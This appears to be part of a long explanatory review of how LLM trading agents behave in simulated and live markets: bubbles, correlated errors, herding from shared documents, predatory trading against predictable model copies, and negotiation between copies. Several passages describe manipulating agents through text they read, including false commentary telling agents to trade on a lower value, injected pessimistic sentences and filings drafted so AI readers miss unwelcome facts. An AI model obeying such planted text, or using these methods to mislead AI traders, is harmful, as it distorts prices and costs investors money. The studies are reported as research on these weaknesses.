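Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects the 5 percent interest rate, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so an exaggerated forecast nearly comes true. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula. In an earlier experiment with people, five of six markets had bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as prices above 300 for at least three periods.

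The experiments covered 15 models, with 6 to 20 markets for each. Four models, including o3 and o3-mini, produced a bubble every time. Ten never did, and for three of these, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, prices stayed at or very near 60. Only Qwen3-32B varied, with bubbles in 40 percent of its markets. Copies of most models differed somewhat in their forecasts, but these differences almost never changed the outcome.

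The mixed market had one agent from each of six models. Two of these models always produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, and the other four never did. Bubbles formed in about half of the mixed market's 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm. One trial run is therefore much more informative for a single-model market than for this mixture. Single-model markets were predictable but not necessarily safe, since a market of o3-mini copies reliably overpriced the asset. Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture of six models, and other mixtures might be steadier.

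Their data also show how much the six different models shared the same errors. They split the average squared forecast error into a common part, the error of the average forecast, and a part due to the spread of the forecasts. The common part made up 41 percent, compared with about 17 percent for six equally accurate and independent forecasters. By the averaging formula, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the models' errors. The comparison is only rough because the forecasts helped set the price the agents were trying to predict.

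In another test, one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent joined five copies of the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B. Both models started by forecasting 60, then learned to follow the trend. Gemini predicted the other agents' forecasts well enough to earn more than they did, and its markets had sharper bubbles than markets of six Qwen copies. Agents had an incentive to follow the trend because they earned money for predicting the price, whether or not the price was right. A trader who could bet against the asset and wait for its payments would have had more reason to resist the trend.

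### Knowing a value and pooling information

In all of these share and forecasting markets, an agent could work out the fundamental value from its own prompt. An accurate price therefore shows that the model can do a short calculation, or read the number 14, and act on the result. The traders had no separate information to pool, so one copy could have supplied the answer without a market. Some of the models may also have memorized the answer. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini could identify the experiment that Saxena and colleagues had copied, and Gemini sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions.

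*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that prices moved steadily closer to value as AI traders who shared accurate information replaced noise traders. Misleading news could lead all the AI traders astray.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested a market of 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with a private limit between $0.75 and $3.25. Together, the limits implied a price of $2.00 and six trades a round, but no agent could calculate this alone because each knew only its own limit and the history of offers. In Smith's 1962 experiment, people in this position came close to the right price within a few rounds. Struski and colleagues ran ten markets for each of three models, and the table compares the fifth and last rounds.

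| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

Nearly all the GPT-5.4 copies improved on the best offer by one cent at a time and waited for the other side to give in, so many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. A longer time limit would probably have allowed more trades. The copies had no common value to misjudge, so this failure came from their shared bargaining habit. A few less patient traders might have led to more trades, but Struski and colleagues did not mix models.

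To separate calculation from pooling, an experimenter could draw a new buyback value for each market and give every copy a private estimate of it. Suppose each of 20 estimates is off by about 4, independently of the others, and the model reads every estimate as 2 too high. The experimenter would compare the market price with three benchmarks:

- One copy that sees only its own estimate would typically be off by 4.5.
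- One copy that sees all 20 estimates would be off by 2.2.
- An unbiased reader of all 20 estimates would be off by 0.9.

A price error of 4.5 would mean the market had pooled none of the copies' information, and an error of 2.2 would mean it had pooled all of it, with most of the remaining error coming from the model's shared misreading. Running the same markets with several equally accurate models would then show whether a mixture brings the error closer to 0.9. The experiment could not detect pooling in the market with a known value of 14, because a copy that saw everything would have no advantage over one that saw only its own prompt.

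Galanis's markets could test whether traders pooled their information but not whether they misread it, because the facts were certain. Human performance would be a fairer standard for AI traders than perfect pooling. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. There is no comparable figure for AI traders in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, found no study that had applied even the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

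## 2026: When every AI trader reads the same text

The agents in those asset markets read little besides prices and their own instructions. Traders in real markets also read news and commentary, much of which reaches all of them. When AI traders make the same mistake, the cause may be the weights they share or a text they have all read. Adding a second model to a market can reduce the effect of a mistake that comes from the weights, but may not help when the mistake comes from news that both models read.

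### Splitting an order into two parts

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Ross, So and colleagues, starts from the idea that only part of an order responds to mispricing. Suppose a share trades at 100 and the evidence puts its value at 120. The gap is 20, and a trader who buys because of the gap pushes the price toward value. Ross and colleagues call this part of the order corrective. They estimate it by fitting a line through many orders from the same trader:

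order = λ × gap + remainder

Here λ measures how strongly the trader responds to a gap. A trader with a λ of 1.5 buys 30 shares on average when the gap is 20. If it buys 36, the remainder is 6. The remainder contains everything else that affected the order, such as chance, a recent price trend, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash.

By the averaging formula, the variance of the average remainder cannot fall below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of the remainders and ρ is their average correlation.

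To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, fitted a line for each model on some of the scenarios and calculated its remainders on the others. They correlated these remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general tests of capability had more strongly correlated remainders, and capability accounted for about half of the variation in correlation among pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

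The result about companies is weak. The models came from a list with two from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs could be from the same company. Kim and colleagues, who compared hundreds of models, did find more agreement within companies. The result about capability is stronger, but each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs provide much less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

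The measure captures how similarly models respond to a scenario, whether or not the response is right, so remainders are not necessarily mistakes. If a scenario includes a sensible warning from an analyst, several good models may buy a little less because of it, and their remainders will be correlated. Weak models that misread the warning in different ways would have less correlated remainders and trade worse.

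### Accurate signals and false commentary

Ross and colleagues next simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside noise traders for 100 rounds. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. The AI traders saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the asset's value. The price rose or fell in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales.

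For all three models, the price stayed closer to value in markets with a larger share of AI traders. The table shows averages over five runs for markets with only AI traders.

| Model | Response to a gap (λ) | Average distance of price from value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The model with the lowest capability scores produced the most accurate price, apparently because it placed the largest orders when it saw a gap between the price and the estimated value. Noise traders are easy to beat because they ignore value. A one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it should beat them too.

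In another set of markets, every AI trader read eight comments about the market in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, every order still moved the price toward value. When all eight misleadingly claimed that the estimate of value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the price became less accurate as the share of AI traders grew. In markets with only AI traders, the price was on average five to seven times as far from value as in markets with only noise traders. Only 68 percent of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent from Haiku and 42 percent from Sonnet went in the right direction.

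These results partly reflect the agents following instructions, because the comments also told them to trade on the lower figure. An agent that complied fully would keep selling an asset worth 100 until its price fell to between 77 and 80. Ross and colleagues did not test the false claim without the instruction. They ran only three markets for each combination of model and AI share, so the exact multiples and the ranking of the three models are uncertain, although chance is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

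Text can mislead AI models even when it contains no instructions. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents set prices for competing firms. Adding one pessimistic sentence about the state of the market, with no instruction in it, changed the pricing of agents from four model families, although demand had not changed. Some families reacted much more than others, and larger models were not consistently more resistant.

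### Is there a capability paradox?

Ross and colleagues call their combined result a "capability paradox" because improving individual models does not necessarily improve the market. The name would fit only if more capable models produced worse prices because their remainders were more correlated. But capability can also make the remainders smaller. If better models raised ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 and reduced σ² from 0.04 to 0.015, the lower limit on the variance, ρσ², would fall from 0.012 to 0.009, even though the correlation had doubled. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on both the correlation and the size of the remainders, but they measured only how the correlation changes with capability.

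The market experiments do not fill this gap. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and had the lowest share of correct orders under the false commentary, which fits the label, but it may have been better at following the instruction. The experiments also did not test the prediction about crowd size, because they varied the proportion of AI traders without increasing the total number of traders. Ross and colleagues did combine the models' remainders in random groups of two to eight, and the variance levelled off as the formula predicts. However, this analysis reused the answers to the scenarios and involved no market.

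Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested more directly whether a better model can become a disadvantage once many players use it. They used the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides at the same moment and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose that weaker players lean toward one side, each choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Better players notice the lean and choose the other side with probability q. In a large population, the better players win on average only while their share of the players is below

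f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the limit is 25 percent. Above that limit, the side the better players prefer becomes the more crowded one, and those players lose on average.

In a pilot with 11 agents, Chong and colleagues mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. A control with a shared rule that ignored the other agents produced the same reversal, so the Pro agents may not have been taking the other agents into account. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, because few agents based their choice on it.

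The pilot suggests that users of a popular model can lose by acting alike, but the Minority Game is designed so that players in the majority lose. In a market, traders who agree on the right value move the price toward it. The experiments of Ross and colleagues support the conclusion that traders who respond alike make the price more accurate when their shared information is true and less accurate when it is false.

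### Same documents or same model?

*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, studied trading agents that used retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to an agent's prompt. The agents saw the same market data, had the same fixed risk limits and could not communicate. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose steadily from 0.04 to 0.41. The agents' combined position also became more volatile, and their average profit did not systematically improve.

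Only the overlap in documents changed, so this is good evidence that reading the same documents makes agents act alike. If their errors were as correlated as their actions, the ceiling on the effective number of forecasters would fall from 25 to about 2.4. But actions can also match because the documents are right. Song ran the agents on past cryptocurrency prices, which their orders could not change, so the conclusion that shared documents make a market fragile is an inference.

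A live trial with different models shows how much a model's weights can affect its trades. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents from four model families the same assignment and tools, and $100,000 each in pretend money to trade at real share prices for seven days in October 2026. In each family, one group of ten worked in isolation. All ten isolated Opus 5.5 agents bought the semiconductor share TSM, five of them at the same price in the same second. Five of the isolated DeepSeek V4 Pro agents and two of the isolated Grok 4.6 agents also bought it. At the end of the trial, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol held almost nothing except a fund that tracks 500 large US companies.

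The agents did their own research, so they did not all read the same text. The sample is also small, with one group per family over seven days. But the agents' research assistants ran on the same models in every family, which should have made the families more alike. So the differences in what the families bought probably came largely from the models that made the decisions.

Agents in the trial's other groups could read one another's messages or notes, which gave them another common text. On average, pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents held 14 percent of their money in the same investments, excluding the index fund, compared with 30 to 40 percent for pairs in the four communicating groups. Opus agents that communicated were not consistently more alike than the isolated ones. All 40 communicating Opus agents bought TSM too, and without the isolated group an observer might have attributed this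 to their messages. Fayaz and colleagues conclude that measuring herding requires a comparison group whose agents have no contact with one another.

### Models installed and models that trade

A market with several models may still lack diverse orders, because some models may refrain from trading. Li and Bandyopadhyay distinguish installed diversity, the mix of models that agents run, from active diversity, the mix behind the orders they place. Their mixed markets had five agents from each of three model families. In one experiment, the agents read a notice that a company would lay off 20 percent of its workers. The factual version gave the savings, the loss of a development team and the recent sales. The explanatory version added likely consequences and accounts of how traders were reacting.

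| Model family | Agents who placed an order, factual | Agents who placed an order, explanatory | Share of all orders, factual | Share of all orders, explanatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.0% | 74.7% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen | 48.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| Llama | 18.0% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% |

Each family supplied a third of the agents throughout, and would also have placed a third of the orders if all three families had been equally willing to trade. A text changes the mix of orders only if it affects the families' activity in different proportions, so a notice that doubled every family's activity would not change the mix.

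All the Mistral orders were purchases and most of the Qwen orders were sales. Across 30 markets, the explanatory notice therefore turned a surplus of 54 sales into a surplus of 55 purchases. But orders alone can mislead about what the agents think. After a separate announcement about a new share issue, every Mistral order was again a purchase, but seven of ten sampled Mistral agents that placed no order had given pessimistic reasons.

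Rewording an announcement can also change the mix of models placing orders while barely changing the balance of orders. For the share issue, interpretive wording raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points over factual wording. The surplus of sales was still similar, at 29 with one wording and 26 with the other, because changes in the three model families' orders nearly cancelled out.

These first experiments changed several features of the text at once, so Li and Bandyopadhyay designed a more controlled study and fixed its main test before seeing the results. It covered six new events, including a customer contract and the sale of a division. Each event had two versions of its announcement. Both contained the same three factual sentences, and one added a favourable and an unfavourable judgement of those facts. They ran 9,000 matched pairs of markets, then another 9,000 with independently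 worded texts.

The added judgements changed the mix of active models in both samples by far more than chance could explain. On average, 21 percent of orders shifted from one family to another in the main sample and 14 percent in the replication. But the same families gained and lost under both wordings in only three of the six events. After the sale of a division, for example, Qwen gained about 20 points under both wordings, but after a patent licence the changes for Qwen and Llama reversed from one wording to the other. A supervisor who knew only the type of event could not reliably predict which model would dominate the orders.

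The added judgements also made the announcements longer, and the study had no neutral version of the same length, so length may explain part of the effect. The models from all three families were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and stronger models may react less to wording.

Neither study measured whether the price became more or less accurate, because the simulated shares had no true value to compare it with. In the first experiments, large standing orders also kept the price between 99.5 and 100. In the later study, a program moved the price in proportion to the agents' net buying or selling.

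In Li and Bandyopadhyay's formula, each model's error affects the price in proportion to its share of the active agents, provided all active agents respond equally strongly to a gap between price and value. Suppose Mistral overvalues the stock by 6, Qwen undervalues it by 6 and Llama is right. If only these agents set the price and all of them trade, the errors cancel. With the order shares in the table, the price would be about 2.6 too low after the factual notice and 1.6 too high after the explanatory one. If Llama had the large error instead, fewer Llama orders could make the price more accurate.

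### What a mix of models can remove

Ross and colleagues divide the remainder of an order into three independent parts. One part is the same for all copies of a model and comes from its weights. Another is the same for everyone in the market, for example because they have all read one text. The last belongs to the individual trader. If the variances of these parts are A, B and C, then

correlation between copies of one model = (A + B)/(A + B + C)

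correlation between different models = B/(A + B + C)

In a market with very many traders, divided equally among m models, the variance of the average remainder is A/m + B, where A comes from the models' weights and B from the text all the traders read. Adding models reduces A/m but doesn't change B. If traders instead read different texts with independent errors, B disappears and the variance is A/m.

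The table applies this to errors, with A = 50, B = 20 and C = 30. Each trader then has a typical error of 10, and the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.7.

| Number of models | Error of the average, everyone reads one text | Error of the average, everyone reads different texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Varying both the models and the texts they read reduces the error much more than varying either alone. The error could not fall below 4.5 when only the models varied, or below 7.1 when only the texts varied.

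Mixing models may help less than the table implies, because their weights are not independent. Developers train different models on much of the same text, so a misconception that every model learned in training belongs in B, along with a false news story. Shared circumstances can also add to B, as in the simulation by Ross and colleagues, where agents started with identical portfolios and so tended to run out of cash or shares at about the same time, whichever model they used.

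Ross and colleagues argue that using models from more companies "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures. But by their own figures, averaging over many models would reduce the variance of a single model's remainder by about half, from 0.021 to 0.010, even though all the models read the same scenarios. Begin and colleagues also found that errors were less correlated between models than within one, and mixed teams have sometimes forecast better than their best member.

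Live share recommendations look much less encouraging. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same share, all three calls were "buy" about 96 to 97 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority call was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 64.9 percent if their errors had been independent.

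As in Spiro's test of forecasts, the correlation probably overstates how much faulty judgement the models have in common, because one unexpected fall in a share's price makes every "buy" call on it wrong. Zhang also left out of the calculation all days when any of the three models said "hold". More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were to sell, so most of its disagreement with the "buy" calls must have fallen on those days. As with the layoff notice, the recommendations that were counted were less varied than the models that produced them.

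A false text may mislead only some models, whether it is an honest mistake or someone planted it for profit. The others can then dilute the error or trade against it. But the text may also lead the misled models to trade while the others hold back, as the reworded layoff notice led Mistral to trade. Ross and colleagues tested the false commentary on one model at a time, and it misled all three, so a mixture of those three would probably have mispriced the asset too.

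## 2005 to 2026: Exploiting predictable traders

Someone who knows that a text is about to make every copy buy can profit by buying first. Economists studied this kind of profit long before language models, in markets where rivals knew that a large fund had to sell. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) defines the term as trading that exploits or causes another investor's need to sell.

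### Selling ahead of a fund in trouble

In their example, two large traders each hold 8 shares and can hold at most 10. The price starts at 116 and moves by 1 for each share either buys or sells. One trader then gets into financial trouble and has to sell everything, and the other, the predator, knows it.

- Both sell their 8 shares at the same time. The price falls steadily from 116 to 100, so each gets 108 a share on average.
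- The predator then buys 10 shares while the price recovers from 100 to 110, paying 105 on average.

The predator could instead have kept its 8 shares, waited for the forced sale to end and bought 2 more. The price would then have fallen only to 108, and the troubled trader would have received 32 more in total. The predator ends with 10 shares either way, but predation lowers its total cost by 32, so its whole gain comes from the troubled trader.

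Predation requires a market in which large orders move the price and other traders have limited capital. When several predators compete, they hurry to buy the asset back, and the price overshoots less. If they have enough unused capital, they start buying at once and nobody preys on the seller. Predation can ruin a trader who would otherwise have survived, by lowering the price until lenders or the trader's own rules force a sale.

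A predatory trader has to know what the victim holds and when the victim must sell. When the bank UBS Warburg proposed to hire the traders of the failed energy company Enron without taking over their positions, opponents objected that the traders would know what was in Enron's trading book. A fund that needs a short-term loan may be afraid to ask for one, because asking would reveal that it needs cash.

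### Running the other side's model

When traders use copies of one AI model, some of their orders become easier to predict. Anyone who can rent the model can give it the latest news and a typical mandate, run it a few hundred times and count the orders, which nobody could do with the managers of a rival fund. The result also applies to every account that runs the model, so an outsider who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them until the developer changes the model. In the live trial by Fayaz and colleagues, all ten isolated Opus 5.5 agents bought the same semiconductor share. Someone who had run another copy beforehand could probably have predicted the purchases.

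Sampling noise makes a single copy hard to predict but does little to protect a large group of copies. If each copy has an 80 percent chance of selling after a certain announcement, about 8,000 out of 10,000 copies will sell, and chance will typically change that number by only about 40.

Private prompts protect the copies better, especially a hidden instruction that many accounts share, such as a broker's standard prompt. If that instruction lowered the chance of selling to 60 percent, as it easily could, the outsider's forecast would be too high by 2,000 orders. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions of AI pricing agents substantially changed the prices they set. The outsider also has to guess which model the accounts run and what they own, because a copy without shares may have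 nothing to sell.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, worries about the opposite case, in which AI traders can predict people but people cannot understand AI traders. He calls this scenario speculative and cites an experiment in which language models behaved less predictably than simpler learning algorithms. Renting a copy of a model avoids part of the problem, because an outsider can observe what the model does without being able to explain why. But Brunnermeier points out that a model's behaviour changes with its prompts and retraining, so these observations may soon be out of date.

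### Three ways to profit

An outsider can **trade ahead of a predictable order** even when the copies value the asset correctly. Suppose the price is 100, each unit bought or sold moves it by 0.01, and the copies are about to buy 80 units. An outsider who buys 50 units first pays 100.25 on average. The copies' orders then lift the price to 101.30, and the outsider sells at an average of 101.05, for a profit of 40. The copies pay 40 more than they otherwise would have. The price ends at 100.80 with or without the outsider, so the outsider takes money from the copies without making the final price more accurate. If the copies bought less at higher prices, the profit would be smaller.

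Traders who bet against a shared error move an asset's price toward its value, as the outsider did in the earlier example by selling what the 100 copies overvalued.

Shaping the text that the copies read can create a new error. The copies then move the price with their own money, and whoever shaped the text can profit from the move.

Predictable traders do not always lose. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) modelled a market in which a learning algorithm makes returns predictable but can still profit from trading, because the rational investors who trade with it have strong reasons to share risk.

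### Writing for machine readers

Companies already adapt what they publish to the programs that read it. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, studied the reports that US companies file with the SEC. They used past automated batch downloads of a company's filings to estimate how many machine readers it could expect. Companies that expected more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for software to process. Other downloads had no meaningful link with how easy the filings were to process.

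A change in 2011 gives better evidence that companies wrote for particular programs. That year, Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that count as negative in financial writing, and many algorithms adopted them. Companies likely to have many machine readers then began to avoid those words, but not the words that an older, general dictionary counted as negative. The 2023 version of the study, by Cao and colleagues, adds a similar test based on BERT, a language model available since 2018. Managers of companies with more machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on conference calls, where software can analyse their voices.

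A company could check its draft against the same published word lists that its readers used, as it could with a rentable model. The study does not show that the changed wording misled investors, and filings that machines could read easily also led to faster trading. According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down what executives do not want to highlight.

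Companies may be able to predict the effect of their wording even when several models read it. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's controlled study, adding judgements to an announcement's facts reduced the agents' net buying in all six events under both wordings. This happened even though the wording affected which models gained a larger share of the orders in three of the events. Companies choose the wording of their announcements, as do the media and data vendors that pass them on.

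Lee and Park's pricing experiment shows that a manipulated text can affect traders who never read it. Only one firm's agent saw the added commentary, but when two firms competed, the rival's price moved 83 to 99 percent as far as that firm's. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit level and 1 is the level of a perfect cartel, pessimistic commentary lowered average profits from 0.61 to −1.88 for firms using GPT-4o. Lee and Park also tested neutral sentences in the same place on three small models and found much weaker effects.

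A text that misleads one model may not mislead another. Reassuring commentary lowered profits from 0.59 to −1.89 among firms using GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 among those using Claude Haiku 4.5. A market of copies is therefore easier to manipulate than a mixed one, unless the text misleads every model, as the pessimistic commentary did.

Deleting the pessimistic commentary before the agent read it raised GPT-4o's figure to 0.08, while limiting the prices the agent could set raised it only to −1.60. Deletion would also remove true and useful commentary. The attack did not obviously benefit the attacker, since average profits collapsed and both firms' prices fell together. In an asset market, however, a manipulator could make money from the fall in prices.

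Trading systems have similar weaknesses. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that reach systems of AI agents only through the social-media posts the agents read. Some ways of organizing the agents reduced the damage.

### Speculators who create a trend

A manipulator can also influence other traders through the price. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes simulations he ran with Dou and Ji, his co-authors on the earlier study of cartels among learning algorithms. The simulated market includes trend followers, who buy after the price has risen, and a few informed speculators run by algorithms that plan ahead. When the asset's value rises, the speculators push the price above the new value. They then sell as the price falls back to it, profiting at the trend followers' expense.

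The speculators never communicate, and cooperation of this kind is hard to maintain. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan. If no large bubble forms, the speculators can do little to punish the one who failed to take part. When trend-following was strong, the algorithms learned to overcome both obstacles with rules that depend on past prices.

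These speculators are not language models, and Goldstein describes the research as work in progress. Language models might instead be the traders they exploit, because Ouyang and Sui's agents expected price trends to continue, and a market of copies could behave much like the simulated trend followers. In the experiment by Saxena and colleagues, a stronger model earned more than the bubble-prone copies around it. This fits the pattern, although the stronger model followed the trend and did not plan to create one.

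### Can manipulators make prices more accurate?

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulation can make a price more accurate. Their manipulator will give up trading profits to bring the price near a target that other traders do not know. If those traders expect the manipulator to sell 50 units on average, they can treat sales of 50 units as carrying no new information, so the average target has no effect on the price.

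The unpredictable part of the manipulation does move the price, but it works like noise trading. Informed traders expect to win money from the manipulator, so more people pay to become informed. Hanson and Oprea find that this can make the price more accurate on average, which is a stronger result than Grossman and Stiglitz's, where extra noise attracts just enough informed traders to keep the price as accurate as before.

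The Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* applies the argument to markets that forecast climate change, where energy companies might want to mislead policymakers. It accepts that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if nobody else changes their orders. But the possibility of manipulation helps beforehand by giving other traders a reason to collect information and bet more. The post warns that this is not "an absolute guarantee".

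Laboratory results differ on whether manipulators can mislead people who rely on a market. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, some traders had an incentive to distort the forecasts that observers made from the price. They tried, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could destroy a market's ability to pool information and mislead people who relied on it. In the prediction market of Begin and colleagues, hostile copies did limited damage, partly because they ran out of money.

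### What the argument requires in a market of copies

Manipulation can help in a market of copies only if some traders outside the monoculture have enough capital to correct the price. Suppose the copies overvalue an asset by 1 every month, and the asset pays out at the end of the month. An outsider can find the right value by spending 40 a month on research. As in the earlier example of a single rich outsider, all units sell at one price, which falls by 0.01 for each unit sold. The outsider would do best to sell 50 units, which would earn 25 before research costs and remove half the error. The error stays because those earnings don't cover the research.

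Suppose that in one month out of ten, a manipulated text raises the error to 5. The outsider can earn 625 in that month by selling 250 units, which brings its average across all months to 85. This covers the cost of the research, so the outsider enters, and it also halves the error in ordinary months. A second outsider would earn only about 38 a month, so it does not enter.

| Market | Error in ordinary months | Error in manipulated months | Average squared error |
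|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation, no outsider | 1 | – | 1.0 |
| Manipulation, no outsider | 1 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Manipulation, outsider with ample capital | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| Manipulation, outsider limited to 50 units | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

If the outsider has ample capital, manipulation makes the price slightly more accurate on average, as Hanson and Oprea argue. If the outsider can afford to sell only 50 units, the price becomes much less accurate. In both cases, the price is still badly wrong during the manipulated months, which matters to anyone who has to act on it then. An outsider who researches the asset with another copy of the same model would probably accept the manipulated text too, and so would not correct the price.

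The copies can resist a manipulator who only trades, by buying when the price falls below their own estimate, but this defense fails when a text changes that estimate. Writing such a text also costs far less than moving the price by trading, and it may earn the writer a profit, whereas Hanson and Oprea's manipulator pays to distort the price.

Even informed outsiders may not correct the price immediately. An outsider who sees the false text first could buy ahead of the copies and bet against them only later, which would make the price overshoot temporarily. Competition among outsiders should limit the overshooting, as it does among the predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

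The copies also have to stay predictable enough for outsiders to profit from studying them. If the developer left the model unchanged for a year and it kept making the same mistake, an outsider could spend 40 once and use the finding all year. At about 3.3 a month, the research would attract four well-funded outsiders without any manipulation, and competition among them would cut the error from 1 to 0.2. Frequent updates and private prompts make such findings less useful to honest outsiders and manipulators alike. The manipulator still has one advantage, because it needs to find only one text that works and can choose when to use it.

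Brunnermeier expects people to hesitate before trading against price moves they cannot explain, especially if the price could move further from value before it recovers. In a market of copies, an outsider who suspects that a text caused a price rise could run the model with and without that text. If the model buys only when given the text, the text probably explains the rise, and the outsider can check whether it is true before betting against the rise.

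## 2025 and 2026: One model on both sides of a negotiation

When two copies of one AI model negotiate in private, no outsider can trade against their mistakes. Houses, used cars and many industrial supplies sell through negotiation, and people use the prices of past deals to judge what similar goods are worth. If copies negotiated most of those deals, the prices might depend more on the model than on the buyers and sellers.

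### What haggling reveals

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a used machine because a dealer has offered that much. A buyer will pay no more than 100 because a similar machine costs that much elsewhere. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off, so they are negotiating over how to split a gain of 40. Neither knows the other's limit.

Offers and refusals gradually reveal each side's limit. The seller asks for 120 and the buyer offers 50. When the seller comes down to 95, the buyer learns that the seller's limit is no higher than 95. The buyer refuses and offers 70, so the seller learns that the buyer can pay at least 70. Refusing risks losing the deal, so it suggests that the person refusing has a decent alternative. If the dealer had offered the seller 80 instead of 60, the seller would have held out for more, and the final price would have reflected an offer the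 buyer never saw.

Two copies could skip most of this. Suppose their training suggests that such machines usually sell for about 75. The seller's copy asks for 75, and the buyer's copy finds this reasonable and accepts at once. The price shows only that 75 lies between the two limits. It would have been the same if the dealer had offered 40 or the buyer's alternative had cost 200. If a new use for the machines raised every buyer's limit by 40, people who split the gain equally would pay 20 more. The copies would keep agreeing on 75, so the price would not rise even as machines became scarce.

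Copies might instead follow a fairness rule such as meeting halfway. In Anthropic's office sale, one copy of Claude asked $75 for a broken folding bike, another offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. Under this rule, the parties' circumstances affect the price only through their offers. If a seller asks 120 and a buyer offers 50, they settle at 85, but a buyer with the same limit who opened at 30 would pay only 75.

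A negotiation between copies also lacks a check on bad valuations. If a seller's agent thinks a painting worth 75 is worth 300, a buyer who judges it independently will refuse, which is a useful warning. A copy would probably agree to 300 unless its owner had set a lower limit. Independent judgment helps less when the seller's agent values the painting too low, because a single buyer who knows better can keep quiet and pay the low price. The seller then needs several competing buyers.

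### Copies against copies and against other models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the clearest test of whether it matters that both sides use the same model. Nine models bargained with copies of themselves 2,160 times, and then three of the strongest bargained with one another 1,440 times under the same conditions. A buyer and a supplier negotiated over the size of an order and the total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and earned nothing if they failed to agree. The table shows the buyer's average share of the gain.

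| Buyer's model | Seller runs GPT-5.2 | Seller runs Gemini 3 Pro | Seller runs Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

If these shares applied to the machine, two copies of GPT-5.2 would settle at about 85, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro at 78 and two copies of Qwen3-Max at 63. The choice of model alone would move the price by more than 20. Two copies do not necessarily split the gain evenly, because a model can bargain harder as a buyer than as a seller.

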